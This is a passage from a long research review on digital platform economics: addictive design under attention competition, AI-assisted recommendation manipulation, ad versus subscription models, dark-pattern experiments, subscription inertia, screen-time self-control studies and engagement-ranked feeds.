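| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

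When only 0.6 units are available, competition leaves the user worse off even though she has twice as many services. If neither platform had added addictive features, she would have gained 0.22.

The harmful case depends partly on an assumption. When attention is scarce, a single platform earns the same from a range of designs, and Ichihashi and Kim assume that it picks the one best for the user. They can drop this assumption when addictive features cost money to build, because the platform then has its own reason to avoid them. If the features cost enough, competing platforms are more addictive than platforms that maximise their joint profit, whatever the value of *A*, and the firms would all earn more if they agreed to limit addictiveness.

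By contrast, competition always improves quality in a version of the model where features make a service both better and more absorbing. A regulator would therefore need to know whether firms were competing on features of this kind.

### Curfews and subscription fees

A digital curfew (a legal limit on total time) lowers *A*. In the example with one platform and *A* = 1, a limit of 0.69 removes the reason for addictive design and raises the user's benefit from zero to 0.15. With two platforms, the same limit reduces addictiveness only from 0.16 to 0.09 and raises the user's benefit from 0.07 to 0.11. When platforms compete, no limit on total time can eliminate addictiveness, because each platform can still take time from the other.

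A separate limit for each platform would work better. If the user could spend at most 0.5 on each, neither platform could gain by being more addictive, and her benefit would be 0.29. Users would not adopt a curfew voluntarily, because one person's limit would not change how a platform designs its service. Social media can create other collective traps of this kind.

Platforms could also charge a fixed fee and earn nothing from screen time. In the model, they then drop all addictive features, since these only make the service less worth paying for. But the fee offsets some of the benefit to users, or all of it if the platform has no rival.

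With two or more platforms, users can be better off with free, addictive services than with subscription services. Ichihashi and Kim prove this for a user who has a fixed amount of time and no other use for it. With the same function *u*, two platforms and *A* = 1, her benefit is 0.48 under subscription and 0.56 under attention competition. If she drops one platform, she can spend that time on the other, where extra time is worth more if the service is addictive. Each platform therefore adds less to what she could get without it, and has to leave her with more benefit to persuade her to join.

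This result assumes that the consumer sees how addictive a service is before joining and stays away if it isn't worth it. Ichihashi and Kim say their model suits people who recognise addictive features and may avoid a platform because of them, so it is poor evidence that free services are better for people who don't recognise those features.

### When a platform knows what will make a good first impression

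A shopping platform can learn from millions of earlier buyers which products appeal to people at first. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) calls this initial appeal "glossiness". It might come from attractive packaging or from costs that appear only later.

The working paper *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023) gives the full mathematics. Each product is either good or bad, and only bad products produce bad news, at an average rate *γ*. If a bad product is glossy, the gloss hides the bad news for an average time of 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the rate at which gloss wears off. The user knows that some bad products are glossy, and she becomes more confident in a product the longer she uses it without bad news.

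The platform offers the consumer one product at a time and charges her what she currently believes it is worth, so it earns more when she is more confident in the product. Without AI, neither of them knows which products are glossy. The platform offers the product she thinks is most likely to be good and replaces it only when bad news arrives. AI lets the platform see which products start out glossy. Only bad products are glossy in the model, so the platform knows these are bad and can steer her away from or towards them.

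Suppose half of all products are good, half of the bad ones are glossy, and *γ* is 1 per month. If gloss lasts 20 months on average, a glossy product has a 95% chance of avoiding bad news for its first two months. A product without gloss, which may be good or bad, has a 71% chance. If no bad news arrives in that time, the user's confidence that the product is good rises from 50% to 65%, and the price rises with it. The platform therefore has a reason to recommend a glossy product that it knows is bad. If gloss lasts only two weeks on average, the glossy product's chance falls to 25%, and the platform has more reason to steer the user away from it.

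When gloss fades quickly enough, AI makes both the user and the platform better off. When it fades slowly enough, AI raises the platform's profit but lowers both the user's welfare and total welfare. In that case, a larger range of products can make the user even worse off, because the platform is more likely to find a glossy product that she will accept. The proof of this last result assumes that sufficiently many products look about equally promising to her at the start.

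These results depend on the behavioural assumption that the user doesn't realise the platform can see gloss, so she learns nothing from its recommendations or prices. If the platform recommended any product other than the one she already thought best, a fully rational user could treat that as a sign of manipulation. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the platform could not then use its extra knowledge at all. That would protect her from glossy products, but it would also prevent the platform from steering her away from them.

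The model includes only one platform, leaving competition between platforms to future research. A rival that steered people away from glossy products might not win many customers, because the products it recommended would at first look no better than the glossy ones.

### Advertising against subscription

Advertising can inform people about products that suit them, but it can also persuade them to buy products that don't. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) models both effects on an entertainment platform. The platform can charge users a subscription or show them a manufacturer's advertisements, which take up some of their viewing time.

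In one of their examples, a product suits half of all users. An advertisement makes it look promising to 70% of the people it suits and 30% of those it doesn't. Sophisticated users know these rates, so they put the chance that the product suits them at 70% if it looks promising and 30% if it doesn't. Naive users believe a product looks promising only if it suits them, so their estimates are 100% and 23%. The product looks promising to half of each group. The advertisement therefore leaves sophisticated users' average estimate at 50% but raises naive users' average to 62%.

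So the manufacturer gains from advertising only when it reaches naive users. The gain from sophisticated users is zero because the model assumes that demand rises in a straight line with the estimate. The platform chooses advertising if naive users overrate advertisements enough. Otherwise, including whenever nobody overrates them, it chooses subscription.

When a platform is funded by advertising, naive users buy too much of a product that often doesn't suit them. Their extra demand leads the manufacturer to raise its price, which sophisticated users also have to pay. Both groups end up worse off than if the platform did not exist. When a platform is funded by subscription and has no rival, it charges users exactly what its entertainment is worth to them, so they are as well off as they would be without it.

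Many services offer both a plan with advertisements and a paid plan without them. In the model, offering both makes advertising more common, even though the choice appears to benefit everyone. A platform limited to one plan has a reason not to fill it with advertisements, because its sophisticated users would leave. If it can offer two plans, it sells subscriptions to sophisticated users and shows the advertisements to naive users.

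Competition between manufacturers doesn't solve the problem, and neither does competition between platforms. Two manufacturers with identical products would normally cut their prices to cost. But advertisements give different people different impressions of the products, so each manufacturer finds some buyers who prefer its own and will pay more for it. Prices can even exceed what a single manufacturer would charge without advertising.

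Two competing platforms undercut each other's subscriptions until the price reaches zero, because the entertainment costs nothing to supply. If advertisements are informative enough, both platforms rely on advertising for revenue. Naive users see fewer advertisements than a single platform would show them, but still more than is good for them. Ichihashi and Kim's comparison does not capture this effect because platforms in it cannot choose between charging fees and selling attention.

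In the essay *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that breaking Meta into Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram would do little good if all three kept the same business model. The theory only partly supports this argument, because competition does reduce the number of advertisements that naive users see. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a tax on advertising revenue can improve consumer welfare.

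*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models AI chatbot platforms that can place advertisements inside their answers. In the basic version, advertisements only make answers worse, and they do the most harm to users who value the answers most. In an extension, sponsored links can help users find better products or spend less time searching. This strengthens the platform's incentive to advertise, but the platform can capture the value of that help by charging more for subscriptions, so users may be no better off.

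Evidence from Facebook suggests that advertisements bother users little. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) used a nine-year experiment in which the company withheld advertisements from some users. Among 53,166 participants, those with and without advertisements valued access to Facebook about equally. The median value was $31.95 a month, and the study could rule out a median cost from advertisements of more than about 10% of that. Four of its authors worked for Meta, and a fifth did during the research.

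The result does not settle whether advertising harms people. Users who overrate advertised products may not know that they are buying too much, so their answers would not reveal the loss. If advertising raises a product's price, users who never see an advertisement also pay more, so comparing the two groups would not show this harm.

### Which assumptions most need testing

Whether competition makes apps more addictive depends above all on where the extra minutes come from. Competition encourages firms to add features that take time from rival apps, but it may restrain features that take time from sleep or work, because total time on apps is then not fixed. A firm's own A/B test usually can't distinguish the two cases, because it records only time on the firm's product. Researchers could randomly turn on autoplay for some users of one app, then measure their time on all apps and how much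 they would pay to keep each one. The second measurement would help test the model's assumption that such features make a service less worth joining.

Another open question is what people do when they learn about a hidden cost. They may keep the product and avoid the cost, as in the hotel example, or switch to a better product, as in the mutual fund example. Gabaix and Laibson cite a field experiment in which MBA students avoided funds with high fees only when the experimenters made those fees explicit. This supports the assumption that even educated buyers overlook fees. But it doesn't show whether a firm can profit from pointing them out, because the experimenters did so themselves. A better test would have a firm advertise its rivals' fees in some randomly chosen cities and count its new customers.

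The most important assumption for AI recommendations is that people don't adjust for what the platform knows. Researchers could test this by telling randomly chosen shoppers that the platform predicts which products will appeal to them at first. If those shoppers bought the same things as everyone else and were just as disappointed six months later, the assumption would look sound. The six-month wait is necessary because products that seem better than they are get good ratings in their first weeks.

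## Experiments on dark patterns in shopping, consent and subscriptions

Firms that test new checkout pages learn how many more people buy, but they usually keep the results private. Academic researchers have run and published similar tests since about 2019. They can also ask participants afterwards whether they knew what they had agreed to, which firms have little reason to do.

### An identity-theft plan that people had to refuse

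Luguri and Strahilevitz recruited American adults in proportions that matched the census. Participants spent ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their attitudes to privacy. The website then told them that they had a heightened concern about privacy, that it had identified them, and that it had signed them up for a data protection plan with the country's largest identity-theft protection company. After a free trial, they would pay a monthly fee unless they cancelled. The researchers explained at the end that none of this was true.

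Participants were randomly assigned to groups that differed in how hard it was to refuse the plan. The control group could simply accept or decline. In the "mild" group, the first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)", already ticked, or "Other options". People who chose "Other options" could then refuse only by selecting "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history". The "aggressive" group had to get through the same two screens, then up to three more with 10-second countdown timers. On a last prompt, "Yes" confirmed the refusal and "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

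| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, if people who quit count as refusing | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Quit the survey | n/a | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

The mild patterns more than doubled enrolment and annoyed almost nobody, while the aggressive ones nearly quadrupled it but made many people angry. Luguri and Strahilevitz conclude that mild patterns are more insidious because a firm can use them without driving customers away. The evidence on customers' reactions is weaker than the evidence on enrolment, because the study measured only participants' moods and their willingness to take part in more research. The bad moods also came entirely from people who had refused the plan, so a firm that sold nothing else would lose little by annoying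 them.

A second experiment, with 3,777 people, measured the effect of each pattern separately. Participants saw an offer of one free month followed by a monthly charge, presented with zero to three of the patterns. Moving the price into small grey type at the foot of the page raised acceptance from 15% to 30%. A false claim that only three trial memberships were left, with 60 seconds to decide, had no effect.

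The researchers then asked half of the participants, "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" A third answered yes, which meant accepting the plan, but only half of those people later said they had accepted it. The rest did not realise what they had done, so they cannot have answered yes because they wanted the plan. This is better evidence of manipulation than any of the enrolment rates.

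The price after the free month made little difference. At $8.99 a month, 19.8% of people accepted, compared with 17.3% at $38.99, and the gap could be due to chance. Luguri and Strahilevitz infer that dark patterns matter far more than price. However, 74% of participants said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month, so many may have ignored a price they never expected to pay. The researchers think far fewer would actually have cancelled.

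### Whether some people are more susceptible

In both experiments, dark patterns had more effect on people with less education. In the second, acceptance of the plan among people with no more than a high school diploma rose by 11 percentage points, from 7.2% with a plain offer to 17.8% with dark patterns. Among people with a bachelor's degree or more, it rose by 4 points, from 17.8% to 22%. In the first experiment, once the researchers adjusted for income and other characteristics, education made a difference only to the effect of the mild patterns.

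Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, suspected that Luguri and Strahilevitz's participants had not believed they would have to pay, so they added a payment page to their own experiment. They paid British adults from Prolific, an online research panel, to review the website of BeanStocks, a fictitious investment service. Participants could then click "Tell me more" to see an offer to invest at least £10. Those who accepted went to the payment page, where they could choose an amount or cancel. The experiment ended before anyone entered full card details.

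The plain offer had a green button to accept and a red one to reject. The first dark pattern, which the researchers call false hierarchy, turned the reject button light grey. The second obstructed refusal with two screens that offered only a choice between accepting and "more information". The third was confirm-shaming. The analysis covers 1,790 people. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

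| Design | Accepted the offer | Chose an amount to invest | Share of accepters who chose an amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain offer | 48.8% | 7.9% | 16% |
| Grey reject button | 70.5% | 15.1% | 21% |
| Obstruction | 61.3% | 9.6% | 16% |
| Confirm-shaming | 55.4% | 11.3% | 20% |

Zac and colleagues conclude that having to pay weakens dark patterns, which would make the patterns most dangerous on sites that already store a customer's card details. The grey button's effect did shrink in percentage points, from 22 to 7. But the payment page put off most people in every group, including those who had seen the plain offer. In proportional terms the grey button's effect grew, from 1.4 times as many acceptances to 1.9 times as many people choosing an amount. The people it had steered were not especially likely to turn back at the payment page. The other two patterns had smaller effects at this stage,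 and the effect of obstruction was indistinguishable from chance.

Zac and colleagues found no sign that income or education changed how well the patterns worked, and they argue that the law should protect everybody. Their data are compatible with Luguri and Strahilevitz's American data, although the two teams draw opposite conclusions. Zac and colleagues' estimate for education is imprecise. It allows for graduates being about 12 points less susceptible, or 12 points more, than people whose highest qualification is the GCSE, an exam taken at 16. The gap in Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment was about 6 points, well within that range.

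The grey button and confirm-shaming had more effect on older people when they first saw the offer, and the effect grew by about 10 points for every 20 years of age. Obstruction may have had less effect on older people, perhaps because they were more patient. At the payment stage there was no clear difference by age. Financial knowledge did not protect people, even though BeanStocks was a financial product.

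Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty (2026), in *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns*, found that the published experiments reported few significant links between personal characteristics and susceptibility. They take this to mean that dark patterns affect nearly all groups in similar ways. The count of significant links is weak evidence for that, because an experiment too small to detect a 6-point gap between groups would still be counted as finding no link. There is a case for protecting everybody as long as no group is immune, even if some are more susceptible than others. The American and British experiments both indicate that no group is immune.

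### The transaction test

In a 2019 draft of their article, Luguri and Strahilevitz proposed that a design should be unlawful if it more than doubles the rate of acceptance compared with a neutral page. Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *The transaction test*, object to inferring manipulation from effectiveness. A page may sell more because it explains the product better or makes a good choice easier, and banning effective designs would discourage firms from improving their pages.

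Their alternative measures whether a design leads people to choose against their own preferences. The first step establishes how much a person values some feature of a product, such as a promise not to sell her data. Call that value *M*. The second step offers her two versions of the product, one with the feature and one without, at prices that differ by *p*. Her choice is inconsistent if she pays for the feature when *M* is less than *p*, or goes without it when *M* is greater than *p*. Some people make the second choice on a plain page and others on the page under test. The tested design fails if:

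share of inconsistent choices with the tested design > share with the plain design

Suppose a firm offers 100 customers a discount for letting it sell their data, and 70 of them would gain by accepting. On a plain page, many people stay with what they have, so only 30 of the 70 accept, along with 5 of the other 30, who would lose by accepting. That makes 45 inconsistent choices. The firm then preselects the discount, and 60 of the 70 accept, along with 15 of the other 30. Acceptance has risen from 35 to 75, so the design would be unlawful under the doubling rule. But it passes the transaction test, because inconsistent choices have fallen from 45 to 25.

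In the example, ten more people than before have given up privacy that they valued more than the discount, but the test lets other people's gains outweigh their losses. The test also counts choices rather than amounts, so a customer who loses a few cents counts as much as one who loses a hundred euros.

Bogliacino and colleagues first applied the test to 7,430 people in six European countries, under a contract with the European Commission. Participants stated how much they valued data protection, on a scale from nothing to €5 or more. They then chose between two entertainment packages, the cheaper of which sold their data. The researchers set each person's discount €2.50 below the value that person had stated, so the package that protected their data was always the better choice, and paid participants more for choosing consistently.

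Some participants had to wait before choosing, to represent the attentive average consumer assumed in European law. In this group, 38% chose inconsistently on the plain page and 47% on pages with dark patterns. Hiding the data terms behind further clicks had the largest effect, adding 12 points. The other two patterns were an emotional promotional message and a picture matched to how extroverted participants said they were. Among participants who had to choose quickly, 45% chose inconsistently on the plain page and 51% on pages with dark patterns. Time pressure alone therefore increased inconsistent choices nearly as much as dark patterns alone. Across conditions, the effects of the patterns ranged from 6 to 12 points.

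The researchers also tested a transparency remedy in which some participants saw a summary of their choice and could confirm or change it. With time to think, the inconsistent share stayed at 47%. Under time pressure, it fell by a couple of percentage points, which could have been chance.

In a second study, the researchers assigned each participant a value for data protection and paid them that value minus the price of the package they chose. Hiding terms raised the share of choices inconsistent with these values from 36% to 79%. The researchers also tested two versions of a page that used emotional wording and a coloured button. The version promoting the data-selling package raised inconsistency by 18 percentage points, while the version promoting the protective package lowered it by 15. Both versions changed what people chose, so anyone judging them by effectiveness alone would have condemned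 both.

This is a real advantage, but neither study tried the test on its hardest case, a mixed market like the one in the example, where the same default helps some customers and harms others. In both studies, the protective package was better for every participant, so an inconsistent choice meant buying the worse package. Any design that sold more of the worse package was bound to fail the test. A regulator would often face a mixed market, and would first have to find out what real customers value.

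Cookie banners present a similar choice about data, but without a price. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment with 40 people in which removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. It made no difference whether the notice was a banner or a barrier that blocked the page.

### Ticket fees shown at the end

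In 2015, the ticket resale website StubHub tested when to show customers its fees. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment, in which some users saw prices that included all fees from the start, while others saw the fees only at checkout. The second group spent about 21% more and was 14% more likely to buy. At least 28% of the difference in revenue arose because this group chose better, more expensive seats.

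StubHub's customers were making real purchases with their own money, so they could not have been playing along with a researcher. The effect lasted beyond the first purchase and appeared among experienced users, which counts against Gabaix and Laibson's expectation that customers adjust to hidden charges over time. Regular customers presumably knew that StubHub charged fees, but they still had to add them to dozens of listings to compare seats properly, and showing the fees late in the purchase made that harder.

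All the extra buyers saw the full price before they paid, and some may have been glad to have a better seat, so they did not necessarily all lose out. But if people's choices better reflect what they want when they see full prices from the start, most of the extra spending was a mistake. After the test, StubHub switched from showing full prices upfront to revealing fees late in the purchase.

### Subscriptions that people forget

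A subscription can continue for months without the customer making any decision, but when a bank replaces her payment card, she has to enter the new details or let the subscription end. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2023) used this in *Selling Subscriptions*, with data from a payment card network on ten popular services. Cancellations jumped when cards were replaced. Attentive customers would have had little reason to leave in that particular month, so the jump suggests that many had not been paying attention to their subscriptions.

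From the size of the jump, they estimate that inattention raises sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service. The comparison is not a randomised experiment, and the estimate relies on a model of how people decide. Some people may also have let a subscription they wanted lapse because entering a card number is a nuisance, which would make the effect of inattention look larger than it is. Even the lowest of the ten estimates would be a large gain for a firm that had not improved its service.

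Some consumers anticipate subscription traps and avoid them. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, randomised the trial offers that a European newspaper made to about two million readers. Some trials turned into paid subscriptions automatically, and others ended unless the reader chose to continue. Automatic renewal reduced the number of people who took the trial by 24% to 36%. It produced more paying subscribers soon after the trial, as expected if people put off cancelling. But over about two years, readers who had received that offer were roughly 10% less likely to subscribe at all.

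The readers who stayed away behaved like the sophisticated consumers of economic theory, but they could do so only because the offer stated how the trial would end. A newspaper that hid the renewal terms would have signed these readers up for the trial and then charged them too. The experiment therefore suggests that automatic renewal is most profitable when customers do not notice it.

Some customers do not know they have subscribed. For the US Federal Trade Commission's case over Amazon Prime, Chetty and Schaffner ran user tests on a shop that closely copied Amazon's. According to University of Chicago Computer Science's *From Dark Patterns Research to Landmark Litigation* (2026), some participants joined the copy's subscription scheme by accident, and some later wrongly believed they had cancelled. Being good at predicting their own behaviour does not protect people from either mistake.

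### Which patterns and remedies have good evidence

Schaffner and colleagues found that experiments consistently show that dark patterns change behaviour, but that the size of the effect varies greatly. The evidence is strongest for hiding information, which had a large effect on acceptance of the identity-theft plan and on choices about data protection. StubHub's practice of showing fees late had a similar effect on real spending. There is also good evidence that people refuse less often when the option to refuse is hard to see or takes more steps, although obstruction had no clear effect once BeanStocks asked for money. Confirm-shaming seems to have a modest effect.

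The null result for false scarcity may not apply to other products. Few people fear missing a free month of credit monitoring, but a buyer who believes only two seats are left for a concert has good reason to hurry. Sin, Harris and colleagues (2022) found in *Dark patterns in online shopping* that dark patterns made people more inclined to buy on impulse, though the shop was hypothetical and sold a single product.

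Sin and colleagues also found that interventions reduced impulse buying, and that any intervention was better than none. However, Schaffner and colleagues conclude that external interventions against dark patterns have mostly failed, as the confirmation screen did in the transaction test. That screen still relies on customers to find the hidden term and redo the comparison, which they failed to do the first time.

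Changing the page itself has worked better. StubHub customers spent less when they saw the full price first, and people consented to tracking less often when the first page let them refuse. In slides for California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz proposes a general rule of symmetry. A firm that asks people who decline "Are you sure?" would also have to ask people who accept, and it would have to display facts that put customers off as prominently as facts that attract them. The rule would cover most of the designs in these experiments. It may not cover the double negative, which confuses people equally whichever answer they want to give, but ordinary laws against deception might.

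### Online panels and single visits

Clicks that don't commit people to paying are a poor predictor of sales. Almost half of the people who saw BeanStocks' plain offer accepted it, but only 8% went on to choose an amount. The identity-theft experiments had no payment stage, so their enrolment rates are probably too high for every group. The comparison between groups is more reliable, because none of them had to pay.

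Panel members also differ from ordinary shoppers. They are paid to finish surveys, so they may accept an offer just to get past obstructive screens, which would exaggerate the effect. But they also see many web forms and may spot a trick more quickly than most people. Zac and colleagues tested only people on computers, although a grey button may be even easier to miss on a phone. Their figures also leave out anyone who did not click "Tell me more", who may have been less interested in the product.

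Most of these experiments record one encounter with one page. A customer who meets the same trick every week may learn to avoid it, or may get tired of resisting and give in. StubHub's data suggest that experience offers limited protection, at least against fees revealed late in checkout. The researchers also wrote one version of each pattern and measured it once, whereas a firm would refine its designs through repeated A/B tests.

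## Field experiments on whether people want the time they spend

Experiments on shopping can compare what people bought with what they meant to buy. Time on an app is harder to judge, because few people decide in advance how long they will stay. So economists have offered people ways to limit their own future use and counted how many accepted. People receive these offers when they are not already scrolling, so their answers are closer to a considered judgement.

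### Payments and time limits

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song asked about 2,000 American adults to install an app that recorded their phone use between March and July 2020. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day. At the start, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. Almost all the others said they used them too much, and on average they wanted to cut down by about a third.

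The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use of the six apps over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes (39%) less per day than the control group, so much of their usual time on the apps was worth less than $2.50 an hour to them. That alone is not evidence of a self-control problem, since a person may sensibly give up an hour of mild amusement for money. But the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Use is therefore partly a habit, although habits can be good or bad.

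The time limits tested self-control more directly. A randomly chosen 60% of participants could set a daily limit for each app, starting the next day. When they reached a limit, the app closed, and most of them could not reopen it straight away. Limits were optional and unpaid, but 89% of these participants set at least one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such a limit in the last three weeks of the study. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they already spent exactly as long on the apps as they wanted.

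Paying for a lock also takes some foresight. Participants in the control group underestimated their future use by only about 4%, though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent average. Allcott and colleagues estimate that people foresaw about three-quarters of the temptation they would face. They were worse at acting on what they foresaw. They correctly predicted that cutting down would have lasting effects, but when the researchers told them three weeks ahead that payments were coming, they hardly cut down early, even though doing so would have made the paid weeks easier.

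### Where the figure of 31% comes from

Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of the time on these apps to self-control problems. They inferred this figure from a model in which a person plans her use according to what it is worth to her, but temptation makes each hour seem worth *γ* dollars more when the moment comes.

The payments reveal how strongly use responds to money. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced it by 56 minutes a day, so a reduction of a full hour would take a price of about $2.68. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. If the limits removed temptation completely, its strength equals the price that would have had the same effect:

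*γ* = 2.68 × 24.3/60 ≈ $1.09 an hour

Habit then multiplies the effect of temptation. From the way the effect of the payments faded, the model implies that one extra minute a day for three weeks adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three weeks after that, and so on, or 0.49 in total. Those additional minutes strengthen the habit in turn. When temptation is constant, its long-run effect is therefore:

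24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This is 31% of the original 153 minutes.

The researchers observed a change equal to only about half of the 48 minutes. The rest assumes that limits weaken a habit in the same way as payments. If they did, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits. Other assumptions lower the estimate. Participants could often postpone a limit, so the limits probably did not remove all temptation, and most alternative versions of the model produce a figure above 31%. The measured reduction of 16% is better supported, but it came after surveys that guided people through setting their limits, so an option buried in a settings menu would probably have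 a smaller effect.

Neither treatment changed the apps, so the experiment measures how far people exceed their own plans but not how much of the excess is due to infinite scroll or autoplay. In *Digital addiction*, a later brief for policymakers, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) call for more research to separate addictive features from merely engaging ones. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar distinction between moreish content and better content.

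Participants also differ widely from the average. By the model's estimate, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The loss from these problems is about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20 billion a year across all American users of social media. But people can use a service more than they would like and still be much better off for having it. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that each large platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to Americans, over and above what they pay.

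In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' Facebook experiment, the median user valued access at about $32 a month. Valuations like these are strong evidence that people would miss a platform if they alone lost it, but they don't show how people would feel if their friends lost it too.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked how much students would want if everyone else taking part at their university had received a similar offer. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants at their university, themselves included, deactivate together. To encourage honesty, they told students that real offers would depend on their answers.

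| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | must receive $55 | must receive $47 |
| Leaving when others have an offer to leave | must receive $39 | must receive $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The answers are consistent because they compare TikTok with different alternatives. A student who leaves alone becomes the only one of her friends without it. If everyone leaves, nobody is left out. Let *U* be what using TikTok is worth to her when others use it, and *N* what not using it is worth when others do, with both measured against a campus where nobody has it. Then:

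payment needed to leave alone = *U* − *N*

value to her of TikTok's existence = *U*

The average TikTok user loses $24 by using TikTok but would lose $79 by staying off it while her friends used it. She uses it because that leaves her $55 better off than staying off would. The loss from being left out could be measured directly among students who did not use TikTok. On average, they would have paid $65 for the others to leave.

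By the usual measure of consumer welfare, this student gains $55 from TikTok, but by her own account its existence costs her $24. The error can also affect what firms build. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can win customers by making life worse for people without its product. Their example is Apple's iPhone, which displays messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so everyone can see who doesn't own an iPhone. Even a person with perfect self-control can be caught in this kind of trap, and a time limit would not help her.

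When the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, users put a large positive value on the apps' existence, so the students were not simply expressing a dislike of technology companies. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, also asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished did not exist. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users.

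The size of the traps is less certain. The median Instagram user would still have wanted $10 for everyone to leave, so most Instagram users in the study benefited from the platform's existence. A plain survey question also ranked the platforms in the opposite order from the dollar figures. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, while 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer one without Instagram. Giving up an app for four weeks on one campus differs from living in a world without it, but the reversal is a reason not to put much weight on the exact dollar figures.

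No mass deactivation took place on any campus, because the researchers had promised one only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never did. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of a mass deactivation at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no less keen for everyone to leave. A more serious problem is that only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Those who refused probably value the platforms more, although 39% of the Instagram users among them also said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

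### Feeds ranked by engagement

A platform that orders posts by predicted clicks and replies treats each click as a sign that the user wants more of the same. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, tested this assumption on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

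Users preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking to those in a chronological list, but only by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one answer and the average). They liked the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological list. The political tweets it chose were also much angrier, and they made readers angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than with a chronological list. The extra time is therefore poor evidence that people liked what they saw, at least when it was political.

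Milli and colleagues also reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted. The tweets in the resulting feed were happier and less angry in tone. They were also less partisan, but largely because the feed dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Asking users what they want may serve them better as individuals but give them a more one-sided picture of politics. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to work with, and Twitter had already picked half of those for engagement.

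To find out how toxic content affects behaviour, researchers have to change what people see. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) did this without the platforms' help in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension, which hid rude or abusive posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of them for six weeks. The extension hid 7% of what this group would otherwise have seen, and participants were not told when the hiding began.

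Participants who had abusive posts hidden from them spent 1.3 minutes a day less on Facebook, a 9% drop. They saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter, so a platform that hid such posts would lose revenue unless advertisers paid more. They also spent 1.8 minutes a day more on related sites such as Reddit. Some of the extra time people spend on a platform because of abusive posts therefore appears to come from its rivals. Ichihashi and Kim's theory predicts that competition makes services worse under this condition.

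In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments, though they earned nothing by doing so. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think curiosity drew them in, as it did the people whose AI companion hinted at one more thing to say. There was only suggestive evidence that participants wanted more money to read another hateful post than a similar neutral one. There was no such difference for posts that merely contained swearing, and people found these more entertaining than the clean versions, but a firm that counts clicks would treat them the same as hateful posts.

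### Effects on well-being

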